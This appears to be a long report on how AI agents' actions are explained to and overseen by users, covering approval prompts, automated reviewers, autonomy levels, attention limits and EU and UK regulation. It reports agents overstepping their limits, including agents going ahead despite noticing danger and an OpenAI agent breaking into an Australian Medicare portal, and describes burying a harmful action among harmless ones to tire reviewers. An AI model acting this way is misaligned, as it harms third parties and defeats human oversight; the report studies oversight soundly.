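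Only ten of 35 people chose "never" as their rule for private information, although it would have blocked two of the unrequested actions and no necessary ones. Participants could not have known this in advance, and a firm rule was risky because the categories were broad. "Never spend money", for example, would also have stopped the airport ride they had asked for. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but asking about new ones. Similarly, "ask before paying a new account" would help the firm's owner more than "ask before spending money".

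Yan cannot explain why people who wrote rules approved more of the actions they saw. The comparison includes only actions that their rules left for them to decide later, and some participants joined that group after random assignment ended. No participant's real money or messages were at risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, even though their levels of protection differed.

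### Plans, risk tiers and stated consequences

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. It suits the problems that developers most often report, because a user can see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the task or intends to change too much. It would not catch the invoice's new account number. When He and colleagues let participants edit an agent's plans, the participants did not become better at telling which plans to trust. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code shows that users engage with plans in practice, but not whether they reject the right ones.

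Risk tiers, like those in Yocco's matrix, reserve prompts for the most serious actions. Wu and colleagues would also forbid a few actions completely. Both ideas fit how people say they behave. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Among the approaches these studies tested on users, Yan's rules are the closest to risk tiers, but users wrote their own rules and usually chose "ask". Sensible tiers set in advance might work better, a question Wu and colleagues leave to future experiments.

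Better evidence supports stating an action's consequences in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt more than halved unsafe approvals, mainly by supplying missing facts. Yan's participants also read clear descriptions of what each action would do, but those who judged every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. A plain description can tell a user that the assistant is about to buy travel insurance, but she may also need a reminder that she never asked for it.

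Nobody in Hossain and colleagues' study answered more than 12 requests, so it is unclear whether the better prompts would still work after 50. Those prompts also took longer to read, and people may stop reading long prompts sooner. A designer could keep the detailed version for unusual actions and give it a different appearance, as the research on changing warnings suggests. The firm's owner would then see an ordinary prompt for a regular payment and a different-looking one for a new account.

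*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes, but does not test, two further changes to how software interprets the user's clicks. Designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. The software should also let users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, if a developer refuses a command that would delete a folder, the agent might try to delete the files one by one.

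### Automated review in place of prompts

Automated review takes most decisions away from the user. In Anthropic's test, it caught far more planted commands than people did and, unlike people, did not get worse in longer sessions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Comparing the check with an inattentive user may still make it look better than it is. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The company wrote that for someone who carefully approves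 every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

With automated review, the user no longer needs an explanation for every action, but she does need to know which kinds of action go ahead without her approval, what the reviewer has blocked, and why the current action needs her approval. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents with automated reviewers gave users little of this information and little control.

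For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. The owner should likewise review the payment to a new account herself, because software can detect that the account is new but cannot phone the supplier's finance department and recognise a familiar voice. If the assistant handles her routine payments without asking, this may be the only prompt she sees that week, and it can name the person to call.

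## What happens to explanation as agents gain autonomy

The more an agent does between its user's decisions, the more an explanation has to leave out. A user who sees one approval prompt a week doesn't see the hundreds of other actions her agent takes. Users also know less about the work because they no longer do it themselves.

### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator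 has a lot if it runs unsupervised.

The same invoice assistant could therefore work at any of the five levels. The table shows what it would do at each level and what the owner would need to know to use her remaining control.

| User's role | What the assistant does | What the owner needs explained, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests an entry for the bank's form when she asks | Where the suggested account number came from, before she uses it |
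| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work with her, and she can take over at any time | Who is doing what and what has changed, as it happens |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for her knowledge and preferences | What depends on her answer, before the assistant builds on it |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs her consent | The exact action and its consequences, before it happens; and, when she sets the rules, what will go ahead without her |
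| 5. Observer | Makes every decision, and she can only read the log or shut it down | What it could do at worst, before it starts; then signs of trouble, early enough to shut it down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4 with an agent that writes a research report. At level 3, the user is a consultant, and the agent might ask her what she wants from the report. At level 4, she is an approver, and the agent chooses a format and asks her only to confirm it. A consultant needs to know what the options are, while an approver may see only one and have to work out the others herself.

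An operator already knows what she is working on and can ask questions at any time. An approver may get a prompt while thinking about something else, so the prompt has to remind her of the task and of what has happened since she last looked. Explanations therefore become rarer at higher levels of autonomy, but each has to contain more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that formal descriptions of users' changing roles ignore these demands. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, follow the agent's plan and remember its earlier actions, and current interfaces don't support this.

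For an owner who only observes her assistant, most explanations of a payment come too late, because the log records the payment after the bank has sent the money. She would learn more from being told, before she switched the assistant on, that it can pay any account up to $5,000 without asking her.

A user's actual role may differ from her official one. An owner who is supposed to approve an agent's actions but clicks "allow" by reflex is really just an observer. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests, noting that an agent that needs a user's approval to earn money poses much the same risks as one that can earn it alone, if a simple approval is enough, even though the second may seem more dangerous.

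The names of the levels can also mislead, because some scales label the AI's role and others label the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside others, including one by Morris and colleagues in which "AI as a consultant" means a system that helps only when someone calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

### What a user can read in five minutes

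Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour, and its user needs 12 seconds to read and judge each one. Reading them all would take the whole hour. If she has five minutes, she can read 25. If one of the 300 is harmful and she chooses what to read at random, she has a one in 12 chance of reading it.

Clearer explanations can raise this share only to a limited extent. If they halved her reading time per action, she could read the explanations for 50 actions, or 17%. If she then ran ten such agents instead of one, the share would fall below 2%.

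Real agents already produce more text than most people would want to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user prompt set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical session contained about four such turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops). Expert users, who are best able to judge the work, also had the most to read, with about 3,200 words per prompt compared with 600 for novices.

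Many users don't try to follow an agent's work step by step. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of practitioners said they reviewed changes this way. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it, and one said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

When many agents work together, even specialist investigators cannot review all their activity themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. At 12 seconds each, one person would need nearly six 40-hour weeks to read them. The investigators, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also had to examine over a thousand long transcripts. They wrote that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI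 agents that were often unreliable.

### Who chooses what the user sees

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervision at this scale as a problem of dividing limited attention. The user's safety depends on which actions she sees, because twenty-five perfect explanations do not protect her if the harmful action is among the other 275. The agent can choose what to show her, or the designer can leave that choice to fixed rules or a second model.

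The agent has the most information about the task and can ask about an ambiguity that no rule anticipated, such as which of two similar suppliers the owner meant. But the error that leads it to act wrongly may also keep it silent. If the assistant overlooks that the account is new, it will neither hold the payment nor tell the user about the account. If an agent makes three harmful mistakes in an hour but recognises and reports only one, the user will not learn of the other two from the report, however carefully she reads it. Recognising a danger may not be enough either, since many of the agents that Zhou, Xiong and colleagues tested noted one in their reasoning and went ahead without a warning.

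A fixed rule does not depend on what the agent noticed. "Show every first payment to a new account" would show the owner the fake invoice whatever the agent wrote about it, and she can read the rule in advance. A rule to show irreversible actions might also take little of her time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million tool calls and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, she would see two or three of her agent's 300 actions each hour and could read them in about half a minute. The share would probably be larger for a firm's finances, because nearly half of the sample came from software engineering. The judgements also came from a language model, which could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

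Rules fail when harm comes from a combination of permitted steps, as with the auditor's report.csv, or from an action that nobody listed. Broader rules catch more but also flag more harmless actions. If a rule wrongly flags 5% of 299 harmless actions, the user gets about 15 needless prompts, which take three minutes to read. At 10%, she gets about 30, which take six minutes, and she has only five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. It recommends sending people only the cases where their review could change the outcome, but its author had not measured whether this saves attention in practice.

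A second model can use context that a rule ignores. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that scored the risk of clear cases with rules and the rest with a language model. Most of the 125 coding actions in the test were deliberately difficult. To catch every dangerous action, the guard also had to send the user nearly every safe one. It would do better on easier cases, but users most need help with difficult ones.

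Choosing a second model as a guard also means choosing how much risk to tolerate. Turan had language models label the same actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. Although the reviewers were simulated, the gap suggests how much the choice of reviewer could matter. A user who does not know which standard her guard applies cannot tell how much risk it allows without warning her.

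Turan also simulated what happens when a guard asks too often. The imaginary reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard asked about everything, and 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. Suppose the guard asks about 88% of routine actions and the attacker adds 50 of them. The harmful action is then the reviewer's 45th request, when reliability has fallen to 60%, so it gets through 40% of the time. If the guard asks about only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer is still fresh and stops it.

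These results follow from the fatigue Turan assumed, and no human reviewers took part. In Yan's experiment with real people, cutting prompts from 18 to 10 did not make users more careful. The simulation is still a useful warning that a guard cannot make up for its own poor judgement by sending everything to the user.

Some explanations now go to the agent instead of the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says its second model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and explains each block to the agent, which can often choose a safer step. The company also reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. This takes less of the user's attention, but unless the software also shows her the blocked actions, she will not know if her agent keeps attempting something risky.

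The safest arrangement for the owner would use fixed rules to always show her a few serious actions, let a second model add others, and let the assistant ask questions but never remove anything from the list. She could check the selection by reading a random sample of the actions she wasn't shown. If she would have wanted to see 2% of these and she read five an hour, she would find one about every ten hours. That is too slow to stop a bad payment, but it would show her that a rule needs changing.

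### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, shows how people supervised Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

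Anthropic thinks these users still supervise, but in a different way. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which supports this reading because a person has to be following the work to do that. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, so someone who checks less may be making a sensible choice.

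The same figures could also reflect growing habit. Users who have turned off approval prompts can't correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals instead of adding to supervision. Other interruptions had little to do with risk. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

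People can also be busy working with an agent without thinking about what it is doing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described prompting, approving and asking for repairs while caring only whether the final result worked. In Anthropic's later test with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused a planted dangerous command less often as sessions went on.

The number of times users intervene does not show how well they are supervising an agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as a sign of good results with more autonomy, and the rise in interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, in which case good supervision can go with either more interventions or fewer.

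A better measure would be whether people interrupt more often when the agent is about to do harm. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns at random will stop about 9% of harmful ones, while someone who interrupts just as often but at the right moments could stop nearly all of them. Anthropic's rates do not distinguish between the two. They show that many experienced users are still present, but not how well those users judge what they see.

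Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to obtain passwords or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. In Feng and colleagues' terms, Claude stopped to consult the user much more often than to seek approval. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

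Anthropic looked at tool calls outside Claude Code, made by agents that its customers had built. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because a classifier it used sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are less involved in the tasks that are hardest to explain to them afterwards.

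### What users stop understanding

A user has to understand the work to interrupt at the right moment. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer-science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained, what a piece of it was for and what would happen if someone changed it.

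The students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they understood their code less well. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. The agent had marked every edit for review and summarised its work, but these explanations did not give the students the understanding they would have gained by writing the code themselves.

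The students then had to add features to their websites with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did only slightly better at this task. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely tended to understand more. The six who let edits through automatically answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, while the seven who accepted changes file by file answered 77.7%. But the groups were tiny and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, so this does not show that careful review caused the difference. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot.

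With the agent, weaker programmers submitted code as accurate as that of stronger ones but understood it less. Accurate code was therefore no longer a sign that the person could supervise the work. Students who used the agent knew they understood less and still preferred it, which suggests that many users will not, on their own, give up speed for understanding.

Each student did only one short project, using GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The experiment therefore shows that students failed to gain understanding, but not that they lost any. The concern about loss comes from older research on automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The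 paper cites studies of other kinds of AI that report weaker vigilance and critical thinking, but the evidence about agents is still preliminary.

A good display can restore some of a user's lost awareness of what is happening now, but lost skill is harder to replace. If the assistant has paid the bills for a year, the owner may have forgotten that the supplier's account ended in 2417, but the prompt can show her the number. Someone who has never handled the accounts, however, may read "new account, not confirmed" without knowing that fraudsters often change the bank details on an invoice. The prompt would have to explain that too, and she would need more than 12 seconds to read it.

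The paper recommends adding deliberate pauses that make users think, rotating the people who supervise agents, and maintaining the skills that supervision needs. It also warns that developers may train later models on approvals from inattentive users, which could teach agents that the approved actions were acceptable.

In Anthropic's analysis of expertise, users who understood the task better delegated more and also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions met the strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the rating may partly reflect how the session went. Still, the figures suggest that users can delegate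 heavily and understand the task well. They don't show how the experts would have gained their knowledge if they had delegated from the start.

### Whether understanding should limit autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should always keep some control over an agent. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the benefits and risks of agents at different levels of autonomy. They concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, partly because individually safe steps can combine in harmful ways. Efficiency and helpfulness can increase too, so they accept semi-autonomous agents, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

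Their case is about control, but it leads naturally to a limit based on understanding. If the owner cannot tell what her assistant is doing, she can make little use of her power to refuse. On this view, an agent should do no more than its user can understand.

Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is strong evidence for keeping people in control of catastrophic decisions, but weaker evidence for a limit based on understanding, because people caught the error by checking independent evidence and didn't need an explanation of the computer's reasoning. The owner's telephone call to her supplier is also a check against independent evidence.

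Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy also fits the invoice example poorly. It covers systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. An assistant that only fills in bank forms, without ever asking permission, would rank lower on their scale, yet it could empty the firm's account. They recognise this danger elsewhere in the paper, when discussing agents with access to bank accounts. A limit meant to protect the owner would have to depend on what the assistant can do as well as how it works.

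Requiring an owner to understand every action would sharply limit how much her assistant could do. If she had five minutes an hour to review its work, it could take only 25 actions an hour instead of 300. Suppose the other 275 are jobs such as renaming files, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that costs $1 to fix. Letting the assistant do them without review costs her about 28 cents an hour on average. Approving one irrevocable payment with a 1% chance of fraud costs her an average of $48. She has good reason to insist on understanding the payment, but little reason to do so for the file names.

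Another objection, from Feng and colleagues, is that when information is too complex for users to understand, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. He, Demartini and Gadiraju found something similar on a small scale, when people who edited an agent's sound plans made them worse on average. This is a reason to keep people from changing work they don't understand, but it does not show that the agent's work is safe to use. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they see a stronger argument for using them in closed environments, where the agents' actions cannot affect the outside world.

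Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It says such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence on approval prompts supports much of this argument, and requiring approval for everything would divert people's attention to harmless actions.

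The argument is weaker for fast, irreversible actions such as a bank payment, which the owner can stop only by refusing it beforehand. Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from programmers, who can test an agent's output before releasing it. The company notes that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to want independent evidence on whether people can intervene.

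Oversight in proportion to risk also requires someone to assess the risk before the agent acts. Nobody could do this from the text of "make clean && make", and Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed about many actions. If the assessment is wrong, the agent will do the most harm where nobody is looking. Designers can allow for this by treating unknown effects as serious and by limiting in advance what the agent can reach. A coding agent that works on a copy of the project can take thousands of unread steps without destroying the original, but its user still has to understand the changes she accepts at the end.

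Limiting what an agent may do based on what its user understands makes most sense for particular actions rather than for the agent as a whole. The limit should apply when an action could cause serious, irreversible harm and the user has no independent way to check it. For other actions, restricted access and reliable undo can protect the user even if she understands little of what the agent did.

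Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body might enforce a limit on autonomy by issuing an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. To set the level, evaluators would measure how much help the agent needs from a user to complete its tasks. That test would not show whether the user understood what she approved. To find out, evaluators could plant harmful actions, give people only the information that the product normally shows, and count how many of the actions they stop. If most people approved a fake invoice in such a test, the assistant should not be able to pay a new account until someone has confirmed the details with the supplier, even if the user has clicked to approve the payment.

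## Who must explain what, and who carries the risk

The $4,800 payment can hurt others besides the firm's owner. The real supplier goes unpaid, and the bank has to deal with the complaint. In a larger company, the finance department would have bought the assistant and set its limits, a clerk would assign its task, and the supplier might not know the assistant existed.

The clerk needs enough information to allow or refuse this payment. The finance department decides whether anyone in the company should use the assistant, so it needs to know how often the assistant fails and what it can access. The supplier needs to know that an agent was involved, what it did and whom to ask for the money. European law entitles each of them to some information, but mostly for kinds of AI systems and decisions that do not include paying an invoice.

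### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the owner's firm were in the EU, the firm would be a deployer when she used the assistant to pay its bills, but she would not be a deployer when she used the assistant to book her holiday.

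*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and how to collect and read its logs. For a payment assistant, the instructions might say that the assistant does not compare account numbers with earlier invoices. The owner could use this to decide whether to delegate payments at all. But the provider writes the instructions before any invoice arrives, so she cannot learn from them that the account on this invoice is new.

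*Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. The owner's attention depends on how the provider designed the approval prompt, but also on how many prompts she gets and how busy her office is. Awareness of the risk may not help much, since developers who had heard of incidents with agents were no more careful about approvals.

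Article 14 requires an independent check before action in only one case. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Neither article would normally cover the invoice payment. They apply only to high-risk systems, mainly those built into regulated products covered by the Act's Annex I and those for uses listed in Annex III, which does not include paying suppliers. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as one high-risk use, and the law firm William Fry lists assessing people's creditworthiness as another.

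The assistant's other functions could change this. William Fry reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is a high-risk use. If the provider also advertised the assistant for deciding which private customers may pay in instalments, the owner might be entitled to instructions covering the whole assistant, including its payments.

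She would still have to wait for the high-risk rules, which lawmakers have postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

A modest duty has also applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. If the assistant e-mailed the supplier to ask about the new account, the supplier's staff should know they were dealing with AI. They would not learn from this what the assistant was allowed to do or who could stop it.

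### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Outsiders have a stronger claim when an organisation uses software to make a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

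The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was false.

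An expert appointed by that court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether its account was accurate.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Faithfulness is therefore a legal requirement, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not qualify. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result.

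Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must give the allegedly secret information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person seeking the explanation may see. The regulator or court can therefore compare the company's explanation with the evidence.

This standard would be hard to meet for a language-model agent. A credit agency can look up its formula, but a firm whose agent turned down a customer may have only the reasons the model wrote, which might not have affected the decision. To find out what the agent "actually applied", the firm would need tests such as rerunning the case with different data.

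The right to an explanation of automated decisions does not help the owner with the invoice, because the assistant made no decision about her. A supplier that is a company has no personal data. A supplier who works alone could use the general right of access in Article 15 to ask what personal data the firm holds about her, and she might discover the thief's account number recorded under her name. She could use Article 22 to demand an explanation of how the assistant chose that number only if the payment counted as an automated decision with serious effects on her.

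Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an agent proposes refusing a customer credit and an employee clicks "allow", the decision might no longer meet that condition, and the customer could lose her rights under Article 22 even if the employee barely read the proposal.

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 86* could fill part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person was involved. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, but only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk categories, but the Commission's timeline gives no separate date for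 it.

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may add little in practice to the equivalent GDPR right. The European consumer group BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing why an organisation made them. Article 86 probably adds most where an employee formally approves what the software proposes. Even then, a small shop that buys a credit-scoring agent can explain the agent's decisions only if the provider has given it the necessary information, so the instructions Article 13 requires also matter to customers.

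### The UK Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, is applying its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, industry contacts and AI testing programmes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and quotes the FCA as saying the practices are relevant to agents too.

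The FCA wants firms to find out whether customers understand what the firms' AI produces. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had assumed their output was clear. Another firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints, tested the new wording on a sample of customers and found that they thought it was clearer. This test is useful, but customers can find a message clear and still miss the fact that should change their decision.

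According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail. It says customers should still know when a firm is using AI, what it does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA also criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that customers get good results. That priority seems sensible because the owner can use the bank's fraud telephone number but not a description of the model's architecture.

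Firms cannot pass their responsibilities to a technology supplier or a language model. In November, the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. If the owner's bank supplied the payment assistant, the bank would still answer to the regulator for its own obligations, whoever built the underlying model.

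Her position is weaker if she uses a general-purpose assistant from a software company. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from general-purpose language models. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance, covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution of transactions. Delegated authority is a central problem in the invoice case because the bank may know that the owner gave the assistant access, but not whether she allowed it to add a payee.

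These expectations have had limited testing on agents that act alone. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

### What developers disclose

For uses that the law does not class as high-risk, users depend mainly on what developers choose to publish. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agents themselves for only four of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index. A safety report on the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's tools and permissions also affect what harm it can do.

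The AI Agent Index found that developers shared far more about product features than about safety. Its researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Some developers may have run tests they did not publish, or may share results privately with business customers. A small firm's owner probably lacks the bargaining power to ask for those results.

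Even good disclosure to an organisation may not reach the person who uses the agent. The AI Agent Index rates business agents at autonomy levels 1–2 when customers are designing them and at levels 3–5 once they are running. The staff who set up an invoice agent may see and test each step, while the clerk who later works with it sees only an occasional prompt. Unless the company tells the clerk which payments go through automatically, she may assume she still has to approve them all.

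### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Before the break-in, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

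| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency found the e-mail during a daily check of that inbox |
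| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The Australian government announced the breach |

The agency received no warning for 83 days, including at least 29 after OpenAI had recorded the incident. The agency's own systems had not detected the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government had missed the breach.

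OpenAI's e-mail, which Information Age quotes, contained much of what an affected outsider needs. OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It said the model had then read some of the portal's code and configuration, listed the server's files, and saved and opened a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, deleted data or kept its access, and it offered to provide supporting evidence.

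The agency could test the vulnerability itself, but it could not judge OpenAI's account of the whole run from the e-mail alone. OpenAI had the agent's records, and it found the incident only after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If the company had deleted those records after 30 days, it might never have learned what happened.

A right to an explanation on request would not have helped, because the agency did not know it had anything to ask about. The rights in the GDPR and Article 86 also concern decisions about people, whereas this agent had entered a computer system. Outsiders in this position need the developer or deployer to notify them promptly, through a channel that staff watch closely. In a step towards this, the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents at financial firms to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal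 500. But if a firm reports only to a regulator, the people at risk cannot protect themselves until someone passes the information on to them.

### Who is to blame after an approval

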